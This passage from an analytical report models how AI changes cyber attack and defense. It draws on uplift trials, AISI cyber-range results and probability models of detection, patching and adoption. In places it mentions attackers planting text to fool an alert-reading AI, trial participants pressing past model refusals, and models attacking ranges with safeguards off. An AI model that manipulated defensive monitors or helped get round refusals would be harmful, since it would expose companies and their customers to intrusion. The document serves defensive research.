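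The shares come from a few extraordinary attacks, so one attack can change them a lot. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share falls from 18 to 11 percent. Ordinary crime also has different costs. For example, cheaper weaponization wouldn't have helped the clerk's intruder, who already had a working password.

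Estimates of how much AI reduces each cost, the other half of the calculation, are still largely missing. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to give each model a "cost differential score", but their tests measured how many of 50 hacking challenges a model could solve. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old model, solved 11. The researchers inferred from these results where costs might fall. Solving a challenge shows that AI can do part of the work, but the number of working days it saves depends on how long a person would have taken and how much checking the AI's work needs.

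### How likely each step is to succeed

Quantitative risk models come closer to estimating an outcome that defenders care about. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the nonprofit SaferAI, models nine scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

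The models divide the chance of success by ATT&CK tactic. Every tactic in a scenario has a probability without AI and another with it, each conditional on success at the tactic before. Since the attacker has to succeed at all of them, the overall chance is their product:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given step 2) × …

Suppose an attack has four steps with chances of success of 50, 60, 80 and 50 percent. The whole attack then succeeds 12 percent of the time. If AI raises the first step's chance to 75 percent, the attack succeeds 18 percent of the time. Murray and colleagues call the ratio of the second rate to the first, here 1.5, "efficacy uplift".

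If a better defender holds the attacker's success at the last stage to 10 percent, the same help from AI raises overall success from 2.4 to 3.6 percent. The ratio is still 1.5, but the attacker gains only 1.2 percentage points instead of 6. The number of extra victims that AI causes by improving one stage therefore depends on the defenses at every other stage.

The number of successful attacks also depends on the number of attempts. If AI also doubles the attempts, the first attacker's successes triple. Murray and colleagues record the increase in attempts separately as "volume uplift", and a map with only attack stages as its rows would leave it out.

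The probabilities are judgements. Nine human experts estimated values for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a human expert looked for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The two panels therefore agreed most closely on the probabilities for each step, although both could be wrong.

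With the best AI of October 2025, estimated total risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. Uplift was greater for Execution, Impact and Initial Access than for the other tactics, but the results varied widely between scenarios. The falls in the other two scenarios may be partly an artifact, because some simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

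Each estimate is also linked to a model's score on one of two hacking benchmarks, so that it can be updated as AI improves. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), although amateur phishing, which depends on it, had the largest estimated increase in risk.

A stage with no recorded uplift may have had its uplift counted elsewhere, which matters when copying the probabilities into a stage-by-stage map. Some models give Reconnaissance a 100 percent chance of success and count any failure as fewer attempts. Some also give Defense Evasion a 100 percent chance, because the probabilities for other tactics already include getting past the defenses.

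### People with AI, and AI without people

The most direct way to measure attacker uplift is a randomized trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports one conducted at the research organization RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them using AI.

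In the easiest of three complete attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical experience. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants who did so were 1.4 times faster. Most of the estimated effects on completion weren't statistically significant, and the novices' gain in speed wasn't either. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

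Another weakness of the speed figures is that they cover only people who finished, so they may understate the gain in speed. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have given up, in which case the finishers with AI could be less skilled on average than those without it.

Among novices, AI helped most with the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think the AI gave people basic skills and the motivation to continue. If so, early help contributes to some of what participants achieve at later stages, and separate figures for each stage would not show this.

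Newer models can do alone what most of those participants couldn't do with help. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practicing attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Another, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 percent for the first and from 7 to 65 percent for the second.

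AISI also gives the average number of steps each model completes, which is useful when no model finishes. But a model that completes 16 of 32 steps hasn't necessarily done half the work, because one difficult step can take more work than ten easy ones. Both attacks begin after the intruder has access to the network, so the results don't cover reconnaissance or delivery.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave results for a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours and $168 in usage costs, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

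Once a model solves every run, further improvement can be measured by time but not by success rate. The newer model took 64 percent less time. This figure only compares two models, and a company would also want to know how long a human attacker would take. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

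Other tests give a result for one stage or for the furthest stage reached. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark that gives a model a known vulnerability and measures how often it develops a working exploit. For *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the US consulting firm Booz Allen ran 18 models against a live network and used the network's logs to see how far each got through seven stages. At first, only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin's *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (2026) reports that cheap supporting software then closed the gap. Scores for attackers should therefore be reported with both the model and the software around it.

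### Which defensive measure matches each unit

Some official estimates have no usable unit. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) calls AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. The phrase expresses the agency's confidence that an increase will occur but doesn't give its size, so there is no quantity to compare with a defensive measure. Each of the other estimates has a possible defensive counterpart.

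| Attack-side unit | Source | Matching defensive measure | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which attackers use AI for a technique | Guru and colleagues | Share of defenders who use AI for a countermeasure | Only broadly: the World Economic Forum separates extensive users of AI from others |
| Working days or dollars per phase | Rodriguez and colleagues | Defender's time or money spent countering that phase, or the extra cost a defense imposes on attackers | Time, for sorting alerts and emails; Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring the imposed cost |
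| Probability of success at a tactic, with and without AI | Murray and colleagues | Probability that defenders stop that tactic, with and without AI | In part: Bono's trial measured the share of malicious emails that analysts caught |
| People's completion rate and speed, with and without AI | Aguirre and colleagues | The same for defenders, in a randomized trial | Yes, for reported emails, in Bono's trial |
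| Share of simulated intrusions a model completes, and its time | AISI | Share of the same intrusions that defenders stop, and their time | Not in AISI's tests, which had no human or AI responders |
| Furthest stage a model reaches | Booz Allen | Stage at which defenders stop the intruder | Incident records could supply it, but none of the defensive studies above compares it with and without AI |

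The first pair is the easiest to collect but the least informative, because attackers and defenders could gain very different amounts from AI even if 65 percent of each group used it for some task.

Two figures in the same unit are also comparable only if they are measured from the same event. AISI counts hours from the moment a model starts its attack, whereas the alert-sorting record for the clerk's company counts them from the first alert. Suppose an AI attacker needs 15 hours and the company locks the account 3 hours after the first alert. The company seems faster, but if that alert comes 14 hours into the attack, the company locks the account two hours too late.

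The probability pair is the most useful of the six, provided that both probabilities refer to the same attack. Bono's 79 percent is the share of malicious emails that analysts recognized after employees reported them. The attacker's chance of getting through also depends on the emails that nobody reported, so a phishing model can't use the other 21 percent as that chance.

### The defense inside each estimate

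Every figure for attacker success assumes some level of defense, which may be zero. AISI notes that its earlier ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alerts. A model could therefore succeed with noisy methods that might have got it caught in a real company.

Zorz reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security operations center and no human or AI response to incidents. A Windows safeguard for stored credentials was off, the systems lacked the latest patches, and a misconfigured router gave the models easier access to internal services than AISI intended. The range was smaller and tidier than most companies' networks, with no cloud services or real users. It isn't clear whether that made the attack easier or harder.

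Risk models based on past attacks, by contrast, already include the effect of whatever defenses the victims had. Murray and colleagues took their starting probabilities from historical data, and their results for attackers with AI assume that those defenses don't improve.

Suppose 100 intruders would all steal the clerk's customer records if nobody were watching. The company's existing team stops 50 of them and would stop 60 with a new AI system, so the defensive gain is 10 intruders.

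- An analyst who takes the attackers' success from an undefended range starts with 100 thefts. Taking away the gain of 10 leaves 90, but the true number is 40, because the range left out the 50 that the existing team stops.
- Another analyst starts with the historical rate of 50 thefts and credits the defender with all 60 intruders it now stops. This gives minus 10 thefts, because the existing team's work has been counted twice.

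A model's own safeguards cause a similar problem. AISI switched them off for Zero Energy, and Murray and colleagues assume attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous abilities. In the RAND trial, by contrast, half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those needed at least three follow-ups. Refusals reduce attacker uplift, but the company under attack doesn't control them, so it shouldn't count the benefit in its defensive records. Attackers using an open model may not face any refusals.

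Each attack-side record should therefore state both kinds of protection next to its unit.

| Estimate | Target's defenses | Model's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Guru and colleagues, banned accounts | Whatever each target had | In place, though attackers got some help |
| Murray and colleagues, risk models | Historical level, with no later improvement | Assumed absent or bypassed |
| AISI, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" | No active defenders or defensive tools | Not recorded here |
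| AISI, Zero Energy | Security controls and automated protection, but nobody responding | Off |

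## Linking the two maps and calculating a net balance

Analysts were matching defenses to attack stages long before they had to account for AI. Their methods identify which defenses matter at a stage, but a net balance also depends on how many attackers get through it, which those methods don't measure.

### Older ways of matching defenses to attacks

The kill chain paper's course-of-action matrix pairs attack phases with defensive actions, and Hutchins and colleagues filled 22 of its 42 cells. Four tools appear twice. Network intrusion detection, for example, appears under both weaponization and command and control. If AI improved that one tool, an analyst counting improved cells would record two gains.

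Hutchins and his co-authors also point out that a new exploit doesn't help an intruder whose other tools the defenders already block. AI could therefore make attackers much better at the exploitation phase without causing any more thefts. They suggest tracking a series of intrusion attempts and recording, for each phase, whether the defenders could stop the attacker, only detect the attacker, or do neither.

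The US Department of Defense developed a more systematic method in 2015, now known as DoDCAR. The Department of Homeland Security adapted it for civilian agencies as .govCAR ("CAR" stands for Cybersecurity Architecture Review). Bokan and Santos, in *Managing Cybersecurity Risk Using Threat Based Methodology for Evaluation of Cybersecurity Architectures*, describe how it works:

1. Analysts start from a list of things real attackers have done. The National Security Agency's list has 186 of these threat actions, grouped under 21 objectives.
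2. They list the organization's security capabilities, such as firewalls, and where each one sits on the network.
3. For every pair of capability and threat action, they ask whether the capability can protect against the action, detect it, or help with the response. The answers are either yes or no, or ranks such as "moderate" and "significant".
4. They combine the answers into a coverage map, which shows gaps and overlaps.

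The three scores can differ for the same tool. A firewall that drops all traffic on a port protects against attacks through that port, but may not detect or log them. An intrusion detection system watching the same port may detect an attack without stopping it.

Bokan and Santos give an example in which three security tools for mobile phones provide much better coverage together than one does alone, although none covers the first three stages of an attack. CISA (2020) lists "what-if" analysis among the method's uses. For instance, an agency could draw the map with and without a proposed AI system.

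Such a comparison would miss many of AI's effects. Where capabilities overlap, the combined map keeps only the highest score. In the earlier example, automated patching and containment each stop 40 of 100 intrusions and together stop 55, but the combined map would show 40. Gains in speed are also hard to see on the map. Bokan and Santos define protection and detection as happening in "cyber relevant time" but don't quantify it, so a tool already rated "significant" keeps that rating even if AI makes it ten times faster.

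The method's heat map is more useful for calculating a net balance because it shows how often attackers use each action and how many other actions could achieve the same objective, a measure called maneuverability. If there are ten ways to steal a password and AI helps defenders block one, attackers may switch to another. An analyst should therefore calculate the balance for the whole objective, such as stealing a password, instead of for one technique.

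### A procedure for one stage

A net balance compares one outcome with and without AI on each side. An analyst can calculate it in six steps:

1. Choose a stage of a specific attack, and define the events that start and end it. For the accounts clerk's intruder, the stage could run from the login to the moment the intruder reaches the customer records.
2. List the countermeasures that could affect the stage. D3FEND's artifact links and a .govCAR coverage map both suggest candidates, but the analyst has to remove any that the company doesn't have.
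3. Estimate how far the countermeasures overlap.
4. Choose one outcome that both sides affect, such as the chance that the company contains the intruder before the stage ends.
5. Estimate that outcome four times: with AI on neither side, with the attacker only, with the defender only, and with both.
6. Carry the uncertainty in each input through to the result.

For the third step, Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, gives a simple formula. If an attacker has to get past n defenses and each fails with probability p, all of them fail with probability pⁿ, provided that they fail independently. If they tend to fail together, Lohn multiplies the result by a dependence factor, f, once for each defense after the first:

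P(all fail) = fⁿ⁻¹ × pⁿ

Three independent defenses that each fail 20 percent of the time fail together 0.8 percent of the time. Suppose AI lowers each failure rate to 15 percent, but the company uses the same model in all three, so they tend to miss the same attacks. With a dependence factor of 2, all three fail together 1.35 percent of the time, so the company is easier to break into even though each defense has improved.

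Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, warns that a weakness in one widely used AI defender could expose many targets across the internet at once. Lohn adds that people could instruct AI systems to vary their methods, which might make shared failures rarer than they are today.

The fifth step needs four estimates because the two sides' effects can interact. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models the ratio between what an extra unit of AI does for attackers and what it does for defenders. Defenders may start with the advantage, but it can shrink as they deploy more AI, because attackers then gain more from degrading it. If a company uses a model to read alerts, for example, an intruder can plant text to fool that model. An estimate of the attacker's gain against a company without AI would leave this out.

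### A worked example

Suppose the clerk's intruder needs a random amount of time to reach the customer records. The intruder finishes at a rate of μ per hour, so the average time is 1/μ hours. The company detects the intruder at a rate of λ per hour, and then needs a fixed time, d, to lock the account. The chance that it does so in time is:

P(contained) = λ/(λ + μ) × e^(−μd)

The fraction is the chance that detection comes before the intruder finishes. The second factor is the chance that an intruder who is still working at detection hasn't finished when the lock takes effect. The two multiply because the model assumes constant rates, so an intruder who has been working for an hour is no closer to finishing than one who has just started.

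Without AI, both rates are 1 per hour. AI doubles the intruder's rate and triples the company's. The table gives the chance of containment when the company can lock the account immediately and when approval takes half an hour.

| Who uses AI | Intruder's rate (μ) | Detection rate (λ) | Contained, no delay | Contained, half-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 1 | 1 | 50% | 30% |
| Attacker only | 2 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
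| Defender only | 1 | 3 | 75% | 45% |
| Both sides | 2 | 3 | 60% | 22% |

If the company can lock the account immediately, AI on both sides raises the chance of containment from 50 to 60 percent. With the approval delay, the same AI systems lower it from 30 to 22 percent. A map of defensive gains would give Detect the same score in both cases, because detection is three times faster in both. The delay depends on who has the authority to lock an account and whether that person is available.

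The half-hour column also shows the problem with subtracting separate estimates. By itself, the attacker's AI lowers containment by 18 percentage points, and the defender's AI raises it by 15. Subtracting one from the other gives a net fall of 3 points, but the actual fall when both sides have AI is 8. The defender's AI adds only 10 points against an attacker who also has AI, because more of the intruders it detects finish during the half hour after detection.

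Better detection can't solve this problem. Even if the company noticed every intruder the moment they logged in, it would contain only 37 percent of those using AI, because the other 63 percent would finish while the lock awaited approval. Cutting the approval time to 20 minutes would be enough to bring containment back to just over 30 percent when both sides use AI.

The company could also slow the intruder. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025), a separate analysis, mentions limits on transfer speeds, account lockouts and human approval for risky actions. If such limits held the AI-assisted intruder to the old rate of 1 per hour, containment would be 45 percent, even with the half-hour delay.

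#### Uncertain speeds

The example treats both speed-ups as known. Suppose instead that experts give 80 percent ranges of 1.3 to 3 times for the intruder and 2 to 4.5 times for the company. Without a delay, the chance of containment is then 40 percent if both values are the worst for the company and 78 percent if both are the best. The range from 40 to 78 percent is too wide for an 80 percent range, since both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes together.

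A better method is to draw both speed-ups at random many times and calculate the result for each draw. If the two are independent and lognormally distributed, the 80 percent range of results is 46 to 73 percent. AI makes containment more likely in about 82 percent of the draws with no delay, but in only about 23 percent with the half-hour delay. Although the uncertainty about AI's speed is large, the analyst would learn more about which side gains by asking the company how long it takes to approve a lock than by getting a somewhat better estimate of either speed-up.

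The size of the gain also depends on whether the intruder's time is fixed or random, although the same side gains either way. Lohn's models of delay give the attacker a fixed time for each defense. If the intruder needs exactly one hour without AI and half an hour with it, AI on both sides raises containment from 63 to 78 percent when there is no delay. With a half-hour delay, it lowers containment from 39 percent to zero, because even an intruder detected immediately finishes before the lock takes effect.

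The two rates may also be linked. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alerts, so an intruder who uses AI to move twice as fast may be easier to notice. Measuring both rates in the same test, with a real attacker and real defenders, would capture any such link.

### When attackers try more often

The number of intruders matters as well as the chance of containing each one. Suppose the company can lock accounts immediately, and AI raises the number of attempts from 100 to 300 a year. Attackers used to complete the stage and reach the records in 50 percent of attempts. They now do so in 40 percent, but the number who reach the records still rises from 50 to 120 a year because there are more attempts.

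The break-even point is 125 attempts, so the company has more completed stages than before only if AI increases attempts by more than a quarter. An analyst can report this threshold without knowing how attempts will change.

Lohn's analysis of large-scale attacks finds the same effect when both sides speed up equally. Each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but each attacker can make more attempts in a given period. If part of the defenders' response doesn't speed up, each attempt also becomes more likely to succeed. In the clerk's case, doubling both rates while approval still takes half an hour lowers containment from 30 to 18 percent.

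The number of attempts is hard to forecast because AI can affect it in several ways. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models offensive AI as bringing in more attackers, some arriving independently and others drawn in by existing attackers. Anterola and colleagues note that if attacks become fully autonomous, their number may depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack.

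Defenders can respond to a higher volume by adding layers. Lohn shows that the number of attacks needed to get through a set of independent defenses grows exponentially with the number of defenses. The defenses in one of the paper's examples are not very good, each failing 43 percent of the time, but adding one of them to the worked example would reduce the 120 completed stages to about 52, nearly the original number.

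This is a strong reply to the worry about volume, as long as the new defense is independent. Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop, but Lohn finds that layered defenses can still stop them. With 15 defenses that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 percent chance of detection at each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through is below 5 percent.

That result assumes that defenders repair every broken defense once they catch an attacker, and that attackers don't share what they have learned. A criminal group that sells an AI tool trained on its own failed attempts would break the second assumption. Each new layer also costs money and may slow legitimate work, so a small company can't keep adding layers indefinitely.

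The choice of outcome also changed the result in a real contest. In *Cybersecurity AI*, defensive agents patched successfully 54.3 percent of the time, while attacking agents gained initial access 28.3 percent of the time. The defenders' advantage disappeared under operational constraints. A net balance would compare how often attackers got in with and without the defensive agents. The original gap of 26 percentage points doesn't measure this, because patching a flaw and breaking into a system are different events.

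### Work before and after an intrusion

The worked example fits detection and containment, which happen while an intruder is active. Patching happens earlier and recovery happens later, so neither affects how likely the company is to catch this intruder in time. Both can still be part of the same calculation if the analyst estimates total losses:

Total loss = intrusions that reach the stage × share completed × loss per completed attack

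Patching reduces the number of intrusions that reach the stage, and recovery reduces the loss from each completed attack. In the next table, the attacker wants to disable the company's systems rather than steal records, and the company can lock accounts immediately. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Case | Intrusions that reach the stage | Share completed | Hours of downtime per completed attack | Total hours |
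|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 50% | 12 | 600 |
| AI speeds up both sides and triples attempts | 300 | 40% | 12 | 1,440 |
| AI also halves recovery time | 300 | 40% | 6 | 720 |
| AI-assisted patching also keeps out a third of intrusions | 200 | 40% | 6 | 480 |

Recovery and patching determine the overall result here, but a table with only attack stages as its rows would omit recovery. For data theft, the third row would show no improvement over the second, because restoration can't undo the theft.

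Patching is also a race between defenders and attackers. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when it appears and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker first exploits it, whichever happens sooner.

They find that successful exploits can increase even if AI speeds up the discovery, patching and exploitation of flaws equally. Suppose 100 flaws join the queue each year and attackers exploit 10 percent of them before defenders patch them. If AI doubles all three rates, attackers still exploit 10 percent, but of 200 flaws, so the number of exploited flaws rises from 10 to 20. The increase can be even larger in the model because a longer queue gives attackers more flaws to choose from and can slow the patching of each one, as defenders have to divide limited resources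 among more flaws.

Yun and colleagues also tested an AI method for deciding how much patching effort to use at different times. On records of real open-source flaws, it reduced the average number of unpatched flaws by more than 90 percent compared with existing practice, without a larger maintenance budget. In separate numerical experiments, it reduced successful exploits by up to 55 percent compared with fixed strategies. The second figure is more relevant to the loss calculation, because patching flaws reduces losses only to the extent that attackers would have exploited them. Neither experiment shows that real maintainers could shift their effort as the method requires.

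The average time to patch is also a poor summary, because some flaws in the data stayed open far longer than most. If AI speeds up the easy patches but leaves these old flaws open, the average may improve while attackers keep exploiting them.

For recovery, the analyst should also check whether AI removes ways of coping without computers. Lohn's review of the offense-defense balance treats backups and manual controls as an advantage for defenders because they limit the damage an attack can do. A company that replaces manual controls with AI, or whose staff forget how to use them, may lose that protection. If downtime rose from 12 hours to 15 as a result, the second row of the table would show 1,800 hours instead of 1,440.

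### When the same discovery helps both sides

Finding vulnerabilities appears on both maps because it is part of risk assessment for defenders (ID.RA-01) and helps attackers prepare an intrusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help attackers, and it treats shifting the balance toward defense as an open problem.

Comparing how many flaws each side finds doesn't give a net balance, because the attacker needs only one that the defender missed. In an example from Lohn's review, a strong defensive AI finds and blocks a million possible ways in, while a weak offensive AI finds only a thousand. If each of the thousand has a 99.9 percent chance of being among the defender's million, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one is not.

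But if the defender's stronger AI reliably finds every flaw that the attacker's weaker one does, the attacker has nothing to exploit. A defender who finds a million flaws to the attacker's thousand can therefore be completely safe or likely to suffer a break-in, depending on how much the two lists of flaws overlap. A test could measure this by giving both models the same code and counting the flaws that only the attacker's model finds.

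Even when attackers and defenders find the same flaw, it matters who acts first. The analyst should track each flaw from its discovery until most users have installed the fix. The outcome is the number of flaws that attackers exploit in that period, so a single discovery isn't counted as a separate gain for each side.

The condition in which only defenders have AI is worth estimating because it sometimes occurs. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a powerful flaw-finding model before it was generally available. Suppose such a head start lasts 90 days, writing a fix takes 20 days, and users take another 43 days to install it, which is the recent average for critical flaws. Fixes for flaws found in the first 27 days would then be installed before attackers get a similar model. For a flaw found on day 60, users would install the fix on day 123, 33 days after the head start ends. A longer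 head start or faster installation would let users fix more flaws in time.

Lohn expects AI to have more effect by speeding up the testing of updates than by writing patches faster. Administrators hesitate to install an update that might break something, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024 when it grounded airlines and disrupted businesses in many other industries. An AI system that could reliably predict such problems would shorten the slowest part of the process, and it would give attackers much less direct help than a better tool for finding flaws would.

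### Can there be an overall verdict?

Lohn doubts that anyone can usefully say whether AI favors attack or defense in general. The review collects nine arguments for each side's advantage, along with 48 propositions about the nature of cyber conflict, and considers how AI might change each one. It identifies 44 possible effects but does not reach a single answer.

One reason is that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things, including the cost of attacking, the damage done and the power to threaten. These can move in opposite directions. A small country might gain influence because AI lets it threaten a larger one's power grid, even if the larger country suffers fewer successful attacks. Effects also differ between defenders. AI could give a small hospital expertise it can't afford to hire, while a major bank already has skilled people watching its network.

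Lohn also argues that a verdict on which side is ahead wouldn't be very useful. Governments will want to improve defense either way, so the important question is how AI shifts the balance. A net balance for one stage largely avoids this objection because it measures a shift in a stated outcome for a particular kind of defender.

The stage balances also can't be added to get an overall balance, because the chances of completing successive stages multiply. In the worked example without a delay, AI on both sides lowers the attacker's chance of completing one stage from 50 to 40 percent, and of completing two such stages from 25 to 16 percent. With a half-hour delay at each stage, the chance of completing both rises from about 49 to 61 percent. These figures assume that the stages are independent, but a detector that misses an intruder at one stage may well miss the same intruder at the next.

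Stage balances also omit AI's effects between stages. The most sophisticated operations often take months to prepare, and AI could remove much of the waiting without changing any stage's figures.

The best reply to Lohn is that some decisions need a single answer. An insurer has to set a premium, and a government may have to decide whether to restrict access to a model. They can choose one outcome, such as expected financial losses over the next year, and measure everything by it. The result is useful for that decision even if it leaves out other things people mean by the balance. Lohn's objection still applies if the government announces that AI favors defense, since lower financial losses don't show that foreign powers are less able to threaten a power grid.

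### The cost of defending everything

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives an economic reason why AI might come to favor attackers. Ordinary security software costs little to run on another machine, but the most capable AI models are expensive to run and often do better the longer they run. Defenders have to pay to run them across all their systems, while an attacker can spend the same money on a few chosen targets.

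Suppose a thorough AI examination costs $200 per system, a company has 5,000 systems, and 2 percent of them have a flaw that an attacker could use. Examining everything costs the company $1 million. An attacker who examines 50 systems pays $10,000 and has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one way in.

Withers nevertheless thinks that AI tends to help defenders at present, and that the cost argument matters most against well-funded attackers. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to the report. If the examination cost $20 instead of $200, the company would pay $100,000 and the attacker $1,000.

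Whether that price cut helps the company again depends on which outcome we measure. Withers defines the balance mainly as the ratio of the resources that attackers and defenders need, which is 100 to 1 at both prices. But a company with a $100,000 budget could examine only a tenth of its systems before and can now examine all of them, so it may suffer fewer break-ins even though the ratio hasn't changed. However, attackers may by then be using a newer model that costs as much as the old one did and finds flaws that the cheaper one misses.

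A stronger reply is that defenders can share the cost. If 4,000 of the company's systems run standard software, the vendor can examine that software once and send every customer the fix. The company then pays only for its 1,000 custom systems, or $200,000 at the original price. Withers acknowledges that widely available tools can help defenders in this way. The cost argument is therefore strongest for software that nobody else uses and for settings that differ between companies.

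Finding one flaw may also not be enough, because an intruder usually has to get past several more defenses once inside. Lohn points out that defenders have an advantage there because they can run large models on their own computers. An attacker has to use the victim's machines or send data back and forth, and either could raise an alarm. This advantage doesn't help against attackers who search public source code, since they can do that unnoticed on their own computers.

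Testing a whole network can also be cheaper than the argument suggests. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated intrusion, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, a company could run a similar attack against its own network every week for under $9,000 a year, although it would also have to pay people to supervise the tests and fix any problems found.

An analyst can include the cost argument in the net balance by fixing the defender's budget and calculating how many systems it covers. Suppose the clerk's company can lock accounts immediately but can afford AI monitoring on only 60 percent of its systems. Against intruders with AI, it contains 60 percent of intrusions on those systems and 33 percent on the rest. If intruders choose systems at random, the company contains 49 percent overall, almost the same as before either side had AI. If they can tell which systems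 lack AI monitoring and attack only those, it contains 33 percent.

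## Checking the balance against adoption and outcomes

A balance for one stage describes one kind of defender. Before applying it to a whole country's companies, an analyst needs to know how many of them use the AI system and act on what it finds. The analyst can then adjust the prediction to match and compare it with trends in patching, intrusions and losses.

### How a leading firm's gain shrinks

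The companies that try new defenses first are rarely typical. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* contrasts "leading-edge" organizations such as Google with "trailing-edge" ones, which rely on old software, understaff their security teams and install updates late. It cites UK government figures from 2025 showing that 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff security training in the past year.

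Suppose 1,000 companies each face one intruder who uses AI, with the same speeds as in the accounts clerk example. A hundred leading companies detect intruders with AI and can lock an account immediately. Another 200 have the same AI system but need half an hour to approve a lock. The other 700 have no AI and also need half an hour to approve a lock.

| Companies | Number | Contained before either side had AI | Contained now |
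|---|---|---|---|
| AI detection, immediate lock | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| AI detection, half-hour delay | 200 | 61 | 44 |
| No AI, half-hour delay | 700 | 212 | 86 |
| All | 1,000 | 323 | 190 |

Containment has risen from 50 to 60 percent at the leading companies but fallen from 32 to 19 percent across all 1,000. Without defensive AI, the 1,000 companies would contain 144 of today's intruders. With it, they contain 46 more, a gain of less than 5 percentage points, compared with 27 at a leading company.

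Locking accounts immediately would help more than buying more AI. If the other 700 companies got the AI system but kept the half-hour delay, the total would rise from 190 to 259. If every company could lock accounts immediately and nobody bought more AI, it would rise to 413.

ASD (2026) similarly argues that the defensive advantage from tools that find and fix flaws depends on organizations adopting them at least as quickly as attackers do, and on having the capacity to check the results and act on them. The adoption field in a record should therefore count companies that act on the AI system's output, which may be far fewer than those that bought it. Where nobody has counted them, the UK figures give a rough idea, because a company with no policy of installing updates within two weeks is unlikely to install them much faster just because an AI system has ranked them by urgency.

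The average should also give more weight to companies that attackers target more often. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that many trailing-edge organizations have escaped attack because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. AI could end this protection by making each extra attack cheap. If the 100 leading companies in the example receive half of all attempts, average containment is 37 percent. If AI makes it worthwhile to attack every company equally often, the average falls to 19 percent, although no company's defenses have changed.

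How far a gain spreads depends on the function. When a vendor uses AI to repair its code, even a badly run customer benefits once it installs the update. An inventory or a network monitor has to fit each company's systems, which takes money and staff. A record for secure software development (PR.PS-06) can therefore measure adoption by the share of people who run the repaired software, while a record for hardware inventories (ID.AM-01) has to use the share of companies that maintain their inventories with AI.

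Even vendor fixes can be delayed or never arrive. After researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, makers of products such as firewalls and industrial control systems had to rebuild and test their own software before customers could update. This took weeks, and products whose makers had gone out of business never got a fix.

The 2017 Equifax breach suggests that a better inventory may not be enough either. Apache announced a critical flaw in its Struts software on 6 March, and Equifax patched most of its systems within days but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed on 30 July. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that an AI-maintained inventory would probably have revealed the forgotten application. But auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate inventory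 and automate its patching, and the company hadn't done it, so it might have ignored an AI system's warnings as well.

The gap between companies may narrow. ASD reports that mid-tier models can match the best ones if the software that coordinates them and checks their output is good enough, so small companies may not need the most expensive models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a 2026 strategy from a Washington think tank, points out that small businesses moving to cloud servers can expect the same standard of defense there as large corporations.

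Cheaper tools help attackers too, though. CSIS expects open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities to lag because they often lack urgency and expertise as well as money. It also says the strongest results for AI-enabled defense still come from controlled or pilot settings, so the figures in many records probably describe the defenders most likely to succeed.

### Healey and Jain's indicators

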